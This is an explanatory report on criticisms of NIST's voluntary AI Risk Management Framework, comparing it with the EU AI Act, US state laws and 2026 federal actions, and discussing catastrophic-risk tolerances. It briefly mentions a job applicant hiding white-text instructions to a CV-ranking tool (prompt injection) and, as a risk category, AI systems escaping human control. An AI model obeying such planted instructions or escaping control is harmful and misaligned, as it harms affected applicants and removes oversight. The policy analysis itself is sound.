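# Criticisms of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and Its Voluntary Approach

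## What is the NIST framework, and what does it ask of a company?

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a set of voluntary guidelines for organisations that build, buy or use artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the US Department of Commerce, published version 1.0 on January 26, 2023, and is now revising it. The guidelines apply to any AI system in any industry, from a chatbot to a credit-scoring model. No federal law requires private companies to follow them, though some state laws and courts have begun to refer to them, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes.

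### Why a standards agency wrote it

NIST is mostly a measurement laboratory. It calibrates instruments, supplies reference materials, runs time services and publishes technical standards. According to NIST, its Information Technology Laboratory, which leads the work on the AI RMF, develops tests, test methods and reference data for computing, along with guidelines for securing federal information systems. NIST had already written frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy. Like them, the AI RMF has a core set of functions, each with outcomes to reach, but doesn't prescribe how to reach them.

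Congress ordered the AI framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The clause, now in the U.S. Code, gave NIST's director two years from January 1, 2021 to work with public and private organisations on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". The framework had to provide standards and best practices for developing trustworthy systems, assessing their trustworthiness and reducing their risks, along with common definitions of terms such as explainability. Because the statute itself called for a voluntary framework, NIST could not have used this clause to write binding rules.

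The drafting took about eighteen months and was unusually open. NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) records a request for information in July 2021, a workshop that October, a concept paper in December, and two full drafts in 2022, each with a workshop and a round of written comments. The final text came out a little over three weeks after the two-year deadline. From the start, NIST wanted the framework to be "risk-based, resource-efficient, pro-innovation, and voluntary", and usable under any country's laws. The text is general because it has to suit a bank, a hospital and a software start-up, wherever they operate.

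(The name may look odd to anyone searching for it today. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order, signed on September 29, 2026, to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and NIST has begun to change its web pages accordingly. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency updated a day after the order, still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.)

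### What counts as trustworthy

Suppose a retailer gets thousands of applications for a few hundred shop jobs. It buys a tool from a software vendor to read each CV and rank the applicants, and recruiters interview people from the top of the list.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. The consequences can fall on individuals, groups, organisations, society or the environment, so the retailer has to think about rejected applicants as well as its own legal bills. The text then lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

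- *Valid and reliable.* The system does the job it is meant for, and keeps doing it. If the people at the top of the list make no better employees than the people in the middle, the tool fails here. NIST treats this characteristic as the base for all the others.
- *Safe.* The system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. This matters a great deal for a self-driving car and very little for a CV ranker.
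- *Secure and resilient.* The system withstands attacks and unexpected conditions, such as an applicant who hides instructions to the software in white text on a white page.
- *Accountable and transparent.* People can find out that a machine ranked them, and somebody answers for the result.
- *Explainable and interpretable.* Explainability concerns how the tool arrives at a score, and interpretability concerns what the score means to the recruiter who reads it.
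- *Privacy-enhanced.* The tool respects applicants' control over their personal information, including facts that it could infer and that they never disclosed.
- *Fair, with harmful bias managed.* NIST is careful to separate the two halves of this phrase. A tool whose predictions come out fairly balanced across demographic groups may still be unusable for applicants with disabilities.

These can conflict. If the retailer protects privacy by never recording anyone's ethnicity, it cannot easily check whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic group. NIST acknowledges such conflicts but offers no ranking to settle them. It says the answer depends on "the values at play in the relevant context", and that the organisation should be able to justify its choice openly.

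### The four functions

The working part of the document, which NIST calls the Core, has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. These are divided into 19 categories and then 72 subcategories, each a sentence or two describing an outcome the organisation should reach. One subcategory under Map reads, in full, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Another, under Measure, is that fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented".

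Those two are typical. They contain no number, deadline or named test, and they don't specify who does the work. The subcategories repeatedly call for a written record. NIST adds that the Core is not a checklist, and a company may use all 72 subcategories or choose some according to its resources. NIST suggests starting with Govern, then Map, and expects companies to repeat the process as a system and its uses change.

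**Govern** covers the organisation as a whole, before it considers any particular tool. The retailer identifies and documents what employment law requires of it. It keeps an inventory of its AI systems, trains the staff who will use them, and makes its senior executives responsible for decisions about risk. Because the CV ranker comes from an outside supplier, the retailer also needs a policy on third-party software and a fallback in case the tool fails. It should also have a procedure for retiring the tool safely.

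In **Map**, the retailer examines the tool in the setting where it will be used. It records what the tool is for (sorting applications for shop jobs) and, by implication, what it is not for, such as deciding promotions. It notes what the tool cannot determine, such as whether an applicant with a three-year gap in their CV was in prison or caring for a parent. It describes how humans will oversee the ranking, which in practice depends on whether a recruiter ever looks at the bottom half of the list. Then it estimates the likelihood and size of each impact, drawing on past uses of similar tools, public incident reports and comments from people outside the team. It also sets its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is ready to bear to reach its aims. NIST leaves that level to the organisation. By the end of this stage, NIST expects the retailer to know enough to make a first decision on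 whether to go ahead.

**Measure** is the longest function, with 22 subcategories. The retailer, or the vendor on its behalf, might run the tool on several years of old applications and compare how it ranks men and women, or older and younger people, with similar experience. The retailer records the test data, the metrics and any risks it cannot measure. Either independent assessors or in-house experts who did not build the system should take part in regular reviews, so a company can meet this point using only its own staff. Applicants should have a way to report problems and appeal against results, and testing continues once the tool is in use.

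Under **Manage**, the retailer acts on what it has found. Suppose the tests show that the tool shortlists applicants over fifty at two thirds the rate of younger people with the same experience. The framework lists four responses to a serious risk: "mitigating, transferring, avoiding, or accepting". The retailer could have the vendor retrain the model, or it could drop the tool and go back to having recruiters read CVs, since NIST wants companies to weigh "viable non-AI alternative systems". It could also keep the tool as it is. Whatever it chooses, it should document the remaining risk, keep a way to switch the tool off, and tell the people affected about errors.

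Employment law may well forbid the last option, and NIST expects companies to obey the law. But the framework doesn't specify how large a gap between age groups is too large. NIST advises companies to halt development and deployment when risks are unacceptable, but each company judges when they are. The retailer sends none of its records to NIST. A competitor with the same test results and a higher risk tolerance could keep its own tool running, and both companies could truthfully say they use the AI RMF.

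### What the resource center does

A small company reading "fairness and bias are evaluated" may reasonably wonder where to begin. NIST's help for such a company is mostly on one website, the Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center (AIRC), which launched on March 30, 2023. NIST's *About the Center* describes the site as a "one-stop-shop" for basic material, technical documents and toolkits. The site hosts the framework's text, a glossary and technical reports.

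The most practical item is the Playbook, whose first complete version came out on the day of the launch. It suggests actions for reaching each outcome in the Core, and NIST describes it in a slide deck as a "more detailed how-to". Like the framework, it is voluntary, so a company can copy the suggestions that suit it into its own guidance and ignore the others.

The AIRC also carries crosswalks, which match parts of the AI RMF to parts of another standard or guideline. A company that already follows an international standard can use one to see how much of the NIST text it has covered. NIST has prepared several, and users submit others. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* sets the conditions that the other resource must be free to use and that the crosswalk must represent the AI RMF accurately and not advertise a product. Listing a crosswalk does not mean that NIST endorses it. A company can say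 it follows the framework without meeting any such conditions.

The use cases describe how particular organisations in government, industry and academia have applied the framework. These also come from users, and NIST's *Use Cases* states that the agency "does not validate or endorse any individual organization or its approach". The AIRC is essentially a place to find and share material. NIST does not offer certification, audits or a register of users, so a company can download everything, apply none of it, and remain unknown to the agency.

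The AIRC also doesn't measure adoption. Its use cases are examples that somebody chose to submit, so they can't be used to estimate how many companies use the framework or how thoroughly. This omission is a little surprising, because NIST writes on a page of supporters' statements that the framework's success "depends upon its widespread use". In the first statement on that page, Jim Stratton, chief technology officer of the personnel software maker Workday, calls the framework a "concrete benchmark" for his company's AI governance. His statement is evidence that Workday found the framework useful, but it doesn't show whether the company's products became fairer or safer as a result.

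In a short section on effectiveness in version 1.0, NIST defers evaluation of the framework, including ways to measure "bottom-line improvements" in trustworthiness, to future work with the AI community. In the meantime, it encourages users to judge for themselves whether the framework has helped them. When the AIRC opened, Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center* (2023) reported that one aim of NIST's Roadmap, a list of future work that NIST or outside organisations might take on, was to use data to measure the framework's efficacy.

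### Profiles

The other way to make the general text more specific is a profile, a document that applies the AI RMF to one technology, sector or kind of use. NIST's first example is hiring. A hiring profile would explain what the functions mean for tools like the retailer's, perhaps including which groups to compare or what to tell applicants. Anyone may write a profile, and NIST encourages people to do so in a fact sheet (NIST, 2025). The agency doesn't prescribe a template.

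Profiles are broader than use cases. In NIST's slides, a bank's account of how it manages facial recognition when signing up customers is a use case, whereas a document on lending for the whole financial sector is a profile. NIST also uses "profile" for a single company's planning exercise. The retailer would write a "current profile" of what it does now (say, no bias testing) and a "target profile" of what it wants to do, then plan how to close the gap.

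The best-known profile covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Version 1.0 of the framework came out only eight weeks after the public release of ChatGPT and has very little on such systems. NIST filled some of the gap on July 26, 2024, when it released its Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the profile helps organisations identify the risks particular to generative AI and proposes actions for managing them. Like the framework, it leaves each organisation to fit those actions to its own goals and priorities.

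A further profile, on critical infrastructure, is at a much earlier stage. Sheh and Stanley (2026) set out NIST's plan for it in *Concept Note* on April 7, 2026. The profile is meant to point operators to specific practices and help them tell their suppliers what they require of an AI system. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) lists several uses for it, including simulated copies of data centres for managing emergencies and control software that alerts human supervisors when conditions turn bad. With the note, NIST invited operators, vendors and researchers to join a mailing list and comment. At the end of September, NIST's topic page still listed the project as a concept note.

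### The main criticisms

Critics of the voluntary approach argue that a company can ignore the framework, or adopt only the convenient parts, and face no penalty from NIST. Critics also object that the framework sets no limit on acceptable risk and lets each company choose its own. People concerned with the most capable AI models add that it offers little on catastrophic risks, which could cause mass deaths. Others doubt that NIST, a small agency whose leadership answers to the Secretary of Commerce, has the money to keep the framework current or the independence to keep politics out of it.

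## Can a framework that nobody must follow change what companies do?

NIST can't inspect companies, order changes or impose fines, so the retailer with the CV-ranking tool could skip the AI RMF altogether. It could also adopt the easy parts (an inventory, a training course, a named executive) and leave out the test that compares older and younger applicants. Or it could write "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" on its website without NIST checking the claim.

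A company that falsely claims to follow the framework might still get into legal trouble, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising. But the commission would have to show that the claim was false, which is hard when a company may choose among the framework's 72 subcategories and set its own risk tolerance.

Competition probably makes the problem worse. Testing costs money, and a bad result can delay a product. If customers can't tell a company that tested thoroughly from one that only says so, the careful company spends money that its rival saves. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to license advanced AI, went further in *What's Missing from NIST's New Guidance on Generative AI*, predicting that "many companies will recklessly choose to ignore" NIST's profiles no matter how complete they became. The group made this prediction while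 arguing for its own bill.

Liu (2026) makes a milder version of this criticism in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, an essay for the Federation of American Scientists. Liu classes the AI RMF as soft law, meaning standards and pledges that carry no legal penalty of their own. Liu grants that soft law is quick to write and that companies resist rules less when they helped draft them. But only reputation and public scrutiny push companies to comply, and outsiders often can't see whether they have. Liu would keep soft law as a first stage but objects to stopping there, which would leave "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability".

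### The comparison with the EU AI Act

The European Union chose a binding law, the AI Act, which sorts systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Companies may sell and operate systems for high-risk uses, the next category down, only under set conditions. The Commission's examples of high-risk uses include CV-sorting software for recruitment, so the retailer's tool would fall under the Act if the retailer used it to hire in Europe.

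Most of the work would then fall on the vendor. It would have to keep a technical file on how it built and tested the tool, and design the tool to log its own operation and allow human oversight. The retailer would have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign someone competent to watch the tool and tell applicants about it. NIST recommends much the same. The Act also relies on self-assessment, since the vendor of a hiring tool normally certifies its own compliance and doesn't need an outside inspector's approval before selling the tool. But in Europe, a national authority could demand the technical file.

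The European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Companies developing the most advanced models must notify the Commission and must assess and reduce the systemic risks, according to the Commission's answers to common questions. Most of these companies have signed a Code of Practice that sets out how. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Commission also describes a complaint form for the public and a secure channel for whistleblowers, so the office doesn't have to rely on companies to report problems.

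The maximum fine under the EU AI Act for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. Breaches of most other duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%, and misleading the authorities up to €7.5 million or 1%, according to Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024). Small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two amounts. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million for breaching one of those other duties.

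Much of this is not yet in force. In July 2026 the EU published a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules. The official text appeared on July 24, nine days before the original compliance date of August 2, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first eight bans |
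| August 2, 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Transparency duties for certain AI systems; enforcement powers for the AI Office and national authorities |
| December 2, 2026 | A ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material; a transparency duty for some content generators already on the market |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring (postponed) |
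| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products (postponed) |

In December 2026, then, the vendor of the CV ranker doesn't have to meet the high-risk rules in either Paris or Chicago. One reason is a shortage of technical standards. Europe wrote the rules before its experts had agreed on how a company would show that it met them. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, says Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

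Enforcement may also be weak. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that national authorities received their powers in August, but can use them only where member states have set the authorities up. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. By contrast, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that with the Omnibus Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

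The Act clearly resolves the complaint that nobody can make a company comply. It is much harder to tell whether the Act makes AI systems safer, because the AI Office has had its powers for only four months and the hiring rules don't take effect for another year.

### The case for leaving it voluntary

Cameron Kerry, a former leader of the Commerce Department, made the best-known defence of the voluntary approach a few weeks after NIST published the framework. In Brookings' *NIST's AI Risk Management Framework plants a flag in the AI debate* (2023), he wrote that the lack of legal force "could be considered a feature, not a drawback". A binding law has to define its subject precisely, and a definition that is slightly off will catch harmless systems or miss dangerous ones. Voluntary guidance can use a looser definition and so cover more systems. The European Commission estimated that its original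 proposal for the AI Act would regulate only 5 to 15 percent of AI systems, whereas any organisation can apply the AI RMF to any AI system it has.

Kerry also expected the framework to change faster than a law could. NIST planned to take comments on the Playbook continuously and revise it twice a year, without needing a legislature's approval. Europe's experience supports his point. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it took eight months to become law, even though the most urgent change was to some dates. But the framework itself is still at version 1.0 nearly four years after publication.

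Other supporters emphasised who took part. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Statement on NIST AI RMF Launch* praised NIST for gathering views from many disciplines. The World Privacy Forum's *NIST releases milestone AI Risk Management Framework to foster trustworthy AI ecosystems* pointed to hundreds of formal comments and expected the text to harmonise basic definitions. Shared definitions are useful even without enforcement, because a retailer and a vendor who mean the same thing by "fairness" and "validity" can write a contract about them, and a legislature can later borrow the words. In its 2026 slides *The International AI Standards Landscape*, NIST still champions an "industry-led, market-driven, and voluntary approach".

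Kerry argued mainly from the history of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary 2014 text on which NIST modelled the AI RMF. By Kerry's account, it had spread to "a large majority of U.S. companies" and to the Bank of England and Saudi Aramco. Before the framework existed, Kerry had thought it was too early for a federal cybersecurity mandate. The framework's spread then created enough agreement on good practice for Congress to consider one.

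Kerry acknowledged that NIST's 2020 Privacy Framework had much less effect. By then the EU's privacy regulation and a California statute were already in force, and American companies had built large compliance programmes in response. Kerry concluded that NIST should act early. But the same episode gives critics some of their strongest evidence, because companies changed their practices in response to binding laws and the voluntary framework that followed added little. The AI RMF did come early, but the EU and several states have since passed AI laws, so it has lost part of that advantage.

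### How guidance acquires legal force

Defenders also reply that voluntary guidance often doesn't stay voluntary. Their example is again the Cybersecurity Framework, and Liu traces how this happened inside the federal government without a new statute. Each agency already had an official responsible for security and an inspector general who audited it every year. In 2016, officials rearranged the audit questions to match the framework's five functions. A year later, a presidential order and a budget office memo gave agencies 90 days to report how they were applying the framework, and an agency that did badly risked losing part of its IT budget. Contractors followed because they wanted the government's business.

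Regulators also added some pressure. Kerry notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission used the framework as a benchmark for sound practice. Ohio, Utah and other states then created safe harbours, which give a company a defence against data-breach lawsuits if its security programme follows a recognised standard.

Liu acknowledges that the method has a clear limit. The Cybersecurity Framework became mandatory for organisations that the executive branch already controlled, but it remains voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure. Liu compares the framework with the Obama administration's 2012 Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary code that the White House wanted Congress to turn into law. The government had no audits or contracts it could use to press companies across the whole economy. Industry called the 2015 draft bill excessive, consumer groups said it was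 full of loopholes, and no member of Congress would sponsor it.

The AI RMF could follow the cybersecurity route, but someone would have to create that route for AI, as Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has been trying to do. In January 2024, Lieu and three colleagues introduced a bipartisan bill to make federal agencies and their vendors follow NIST's AI guidelines. Agencies did not have to follow them at the time, as MeriTalk reported. Industry groups and academics supported the idea, according to Axios' *Senate NIST AI bill gets House companion* (2024), partly because the government would set an example. Congress didn't pass the bill. Lieu introduced a new version, the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026*, on May 14, 2026, and the House sent it to its science committee. FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST's AI guidelines under bipartisan House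 bill* reports that agencies would also have to work with NIST on further standards. Even if such a bill passed, it would not bind the retailer, which sells to the public. It might bind the retailer's software vendor, if the vendor also wanted federal customers and the government wrote the framework into its contracts.

Safe harbours reach further into the private sector. Texas's AI statute, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers a violation through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, contained a similar defence for companies that followed the AI RMF and corrected their violations. Lawmakers postponed the act in 2025, before any company could use the defence.

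These provisions give companies a reason to adopt the framework, but they also create a problem that a purely voluntary text doesn't have. Choi (2025), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, argues that NIST's risk frameworks "disavow concrete metrics or outcomes", and that lawmakers are therefore wrong to treat compliance as a shield from liability. A shorter version from 2024 contrasts the frameworks with traditional engineering standards, which a court can use to judge what reasonable care looks like. If the retailer documents the gap between age groups in its shortlists, accepts the risk and carries on, it has arguably followed the framework. A carelessly drafted safe harbour would protect the retailer because of its paperwork, leaving the rejected applicants worse off than if the framework had stayed purely voluntary. Texas and Colorado reduce this danger by tying protection to finding or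 fixing violations, but the framework they rely on is just as loose.

The newest state laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly bypass the AI RMF. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own safety framework and explain how they take national and international standards into account. A developer can cite NIST in that framework but doesn't have to adopt its text. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws require companies to have a plan and disclose it, which is close to the spirit of NIST's Govern function, but they leave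 the plan's content largely to the companies.

### How many companies follow through?

Kerry's claim about a large majority of companies is difficult to check. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined whether the agencies responsible for the country's 16 critical infrastructure sectors knew how widely their sectors had adopted the Cybersecurity Framework. Eight years after NIST published the framework, the agencies had determined this for three sectors, started to for four, and done nothing for nine. Many companies may well have been using it, but the government didn't know how widely it was used, even in power and water. NIST collects no such figures for the AI RMF either.

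In 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on areas including testing, security and research. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 signatories on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was 53%. Scores were lowest for securing model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

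The scores depend on disclosure, so a company with excellent but secret security would score badly, and secrecy makes the most sense for security. There is also no comparison group, and some of the companies might have done the same things without promising anything. Even so, the spread in scores is informative, because every signatory had publicly accepted commitments and their records still differed enormously.

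The auditors looked at adoption and Wang and colleagues looked at disclosure, but neither measured harm. A company can do well on both while its products still harm people. To find an effect on harm, a researcher would need to know which companies use the framework and then compare, for example, discrimination complaints against them with complaints against similar companies that don't use it.

The federal government still prefers voluntary pledges. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which covers internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

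### The June 2026 order on frontier models

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is an unusual test of the voluntary approach, though it has little to do with NIST. Trump signed it on June 2, 2026. It told agencies to create classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and it let the National Security Agency's director decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The order calls this framework voluntary and disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security observed that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without statutory authority.

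Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but it led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone. Anthropic restored them on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had requested the restriction. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". The company launched the model broadly only after the administration gave what Axios called a green light in July.

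*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues from this sequence that the programme is voluntary in name only. People with quite different politics reached the same view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the scheme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts that a company could refuse once the White House saw a national security risk. 高 (2026) reports her view in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

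Strictly speaking, the order did not force any company to act. Commerce used separate export powers against Anthropic, and OpenAI agreed to a request. OpenAI plausibly agreed because of what had just happened to Anthropic, though this is an inference. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to unchecked and secret power. The secrecy is clear. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration finished the framework by its August deadline but would not release it, and that the capability thresholds are classified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished in September.

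This gives defenders of the AI RMF only limited support. A nominally voluntary programme did coincide, within a month, with a change in how a leading company released its product. But the company probably made the change because the government had just shown it could take a model off the market. NIST has no such power, and the retailer faces no threat of export controls over a CV ranker.

Critics should also be more precise about what they want after this episode. Companies faced consequences under a standard that the public could not read, and officials decided case by case. The AI RMF has the opposite problem, because anyone can read it and help draft it but nobody has to follow it. A law with published duties, a named inspector and a right of appeal would avoid both problems, but in the United States Congress would have to pass it.

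## Does the framework say how much risk is too much, and does it cover catastrophe?

Two passages in version 1.0 are hard to reconcile. NIST first writes that the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance" (reproduced by the AIRC as *Framing Risk*, 2023). A few paragraphs later, it writes that when an AI system presents unacceptable risks, companies should stop developing and deploying it "in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". Its examples of unacceptable risk are cases where significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening, or "catastrophic risks are present".

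The second passage seems to give a rule for stopping, but the rule is hard to apply. A catastrophic risk is arguably present whenever a catastrophe has any chance of happening, in which case the rule would stop nearly every frontier model. NIST presumably means that the rule applies above some probability, but it leaves the company to choose that probability and to judge when it has managed the risk "sufficiently". The other two examples are easier to recognise, but waiting until severe harm is happening would be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

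NIST leaves the level of acceptable risk open because, it argues, that level depends heavily on the setting. It tells organisations to follow their sector's existing rules on tolerance, and to "define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves only where there are none. This works tolerably well for a bank or a hospital, but developers of frontier models have no comparable American rule to follow, since the new state laws make them publish a plan but mostly let them choose its contents. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" where people haven't worked out how to specify a tolerance, and frontier AI looks like one of those cases.

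### Two companies with the same estimate

In a hypothetical example, two companies are each about to release a similar model. Each estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that its model will contribute to a mass-casualty event, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Company A tolerates a yearly chance of up to 1 in 10,000, so it releases its model, while Company B tolerates only up to 1 in 1,000,000, so it holds its model back.

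Both companies follow the AI RMF, because each has determined and documented a risk tolerance, as recommended in the Map function, and acted on it. The public still faces the risk from Company A's model, and Company B has lost sales.

Separate tolerances also don't set a limit on the total risk to society. If ten companies each ran a model at Company A's limit, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such event would be about 1 in 1,000 per year and about 1 in 100 over a decade. Every company would be within its own tolerance, but nobody would have decided that the combined risk was acceptable.

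### Letting a regulator choose the number

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that a regulator list the AI risks that matter and set an acceptable level for each. The developer would then have to present evidence that its activities stay below every limit. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power, where the operator has to show that a plant is safe enough. For a US reactor design, that means showing that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. The paper's sample limits, which are only illustrations, are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for loss of control (AI systems escaping human control), 1 in 10,000 for a widespread increase in discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power.

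Wasil and colleagues compare this scheme with the AI RMF. They credit NIST with giving people a common language for risk, and they strongly agree with the sentence on halting. But companies are free to ignore the framework, and NIST doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk in any domain. Wasil and colleagues would have a regulator examine the technical evidence and the company's security and safety culture, then decide whether the company has managed the risk sufficiently.

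The proposal's sample limits don't specify a time period, so 1 in 100,000 could mean per year or per model, which are very different limits. A bigger problem is the evidence the proposal requires. Wasil and colleagues want developers to show that they understand what happens inside a model, but acknowledged in 2024 that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case. A strict regulator might therefore have had to refuse every frontier model. Refusing them all may have been right, but it is a much bigger step than adding a number to NIST's text.

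### How would a company set a tolerance?

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that NIST recommends defining risk tolerances but "does not provide much guidance for how to define or use them". They found British government guidance similarly general.

Their paper shows that the company has to choose which harms count, over what period and in which places. For cyberattacks, which would happen even without its model, it has to decide whether to count the total risk or only the increase the model causes, and whether the baseline already includes competitors' models. If every company counts only the small risk it adds to a reckless industry, every company can look safe. The company also has to weigh harms against benefits and the cost of precautions, and decide how cautious to be when the estimates are poor.

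Regulators in other industries have made these choices. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of official limits that includes one British and one Swiss limit for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The table compares the 1 in 100,000 estimate with those limits and the two invented ones.

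| Who set the limit | Unacceptable above (per year) | Acceptable below (per year) | Verdict on 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A (invented) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Release |
| Company B (invented) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Hold back |
| UK, transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | In between |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | Unacceptable |

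Many industries use a pair of limits like the British one. If a risk falls between the two, the operator typically has to keep reducing it until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Company A could not simply release its model under such a rule.

The table partly supports NIST, because even mature industries disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable. But in the British and Swiss cases, a public body chose the figure.

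### Are the estimates good enough for a limit?

Risk estimates are probably not yet good enough to support a strict numerical limit. Koessler and colleagues point out that there are few past incidents to learn from and that AI systems are poorly understood. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence on terrorists. The two-company example therefore assumes an unrealistically precise estimate. If the honest estimate were a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, both companies' limits would fall inside it, and neither would settle whether to release. A hard limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate.

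Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mostly indirectly:

1. A company or regulator decides how much risk is acceptable.
2. It traces the steps by which a model could lead to the harm.
3. It works out which abilities would push the risk above the acceptable level unless the company added safeguards.

Those abilities become capability thresholds. One might be the ability to give a novice substantial help with making a biological weapon. Testing for that is difficult, but much easier than estimating the probability of an attack. The risk threshold informs the decision but doesn't determine it, and could be given more weight as estimates improve. Koessler and colleagues want companies to start experimenting with such thresholds, though they think regulators have the most legitimacy to set them.

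Uncertainty is a good reason for NIST not to set a risk limit of 1 in 100,000, but a much weaker reason for not explaining how to choose a risk tolerance or not naming some AI abilities that should make a company stop.

### What NIST has written about catastrophe

While NIST was drafting the framework, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues at UC Berkeley wrote passages on this subject that it could have put straight into version 1.0. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), they asked NIST to have companies look for misuses as well as intended uses, include catastrophic risks in their assessments, check for harm to human rights, and report the risk factors they found.

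The group's most concrete passage was a scale for rating impacts from "very low" to "very high", taken almost unchanged from an older NIST guide to information security. The group expanded the "high" level to include factors that could lead to catastrophe, such as failures that hit several essential services at once, badly specified goals, and a model that helps to improve AI itself. It also advised companies not to ignore a scenario just because they couldn't yet measure its probability.

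Version 1.0 includes some of these ideas, though it isn't clear how much the Berkeley group influenced NIST. NIST asks companies to document impacts on society and the planet, and to consider ways of tracking risks that are hard to measure. It also included the sentence on halting, but not the scale with its list of factors. In a revision a month after the release, Barrett and colleagues judged that NIST had so far treated catastrophic risks more as a challenge than as a subject for detailed guidance. They matched their own passages to NIST's subcategories so that companies could use the passages anyway.

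They also wanted a separate profile for general-purpose AI. Only a few companies build the largest of these systems, so NIST could ask a lot of those companies without burdening the retailer that uses AI to rank CVs. NIST partly met this request in July 2024 with its generative AI profile, which an executive order from President Biden had required.

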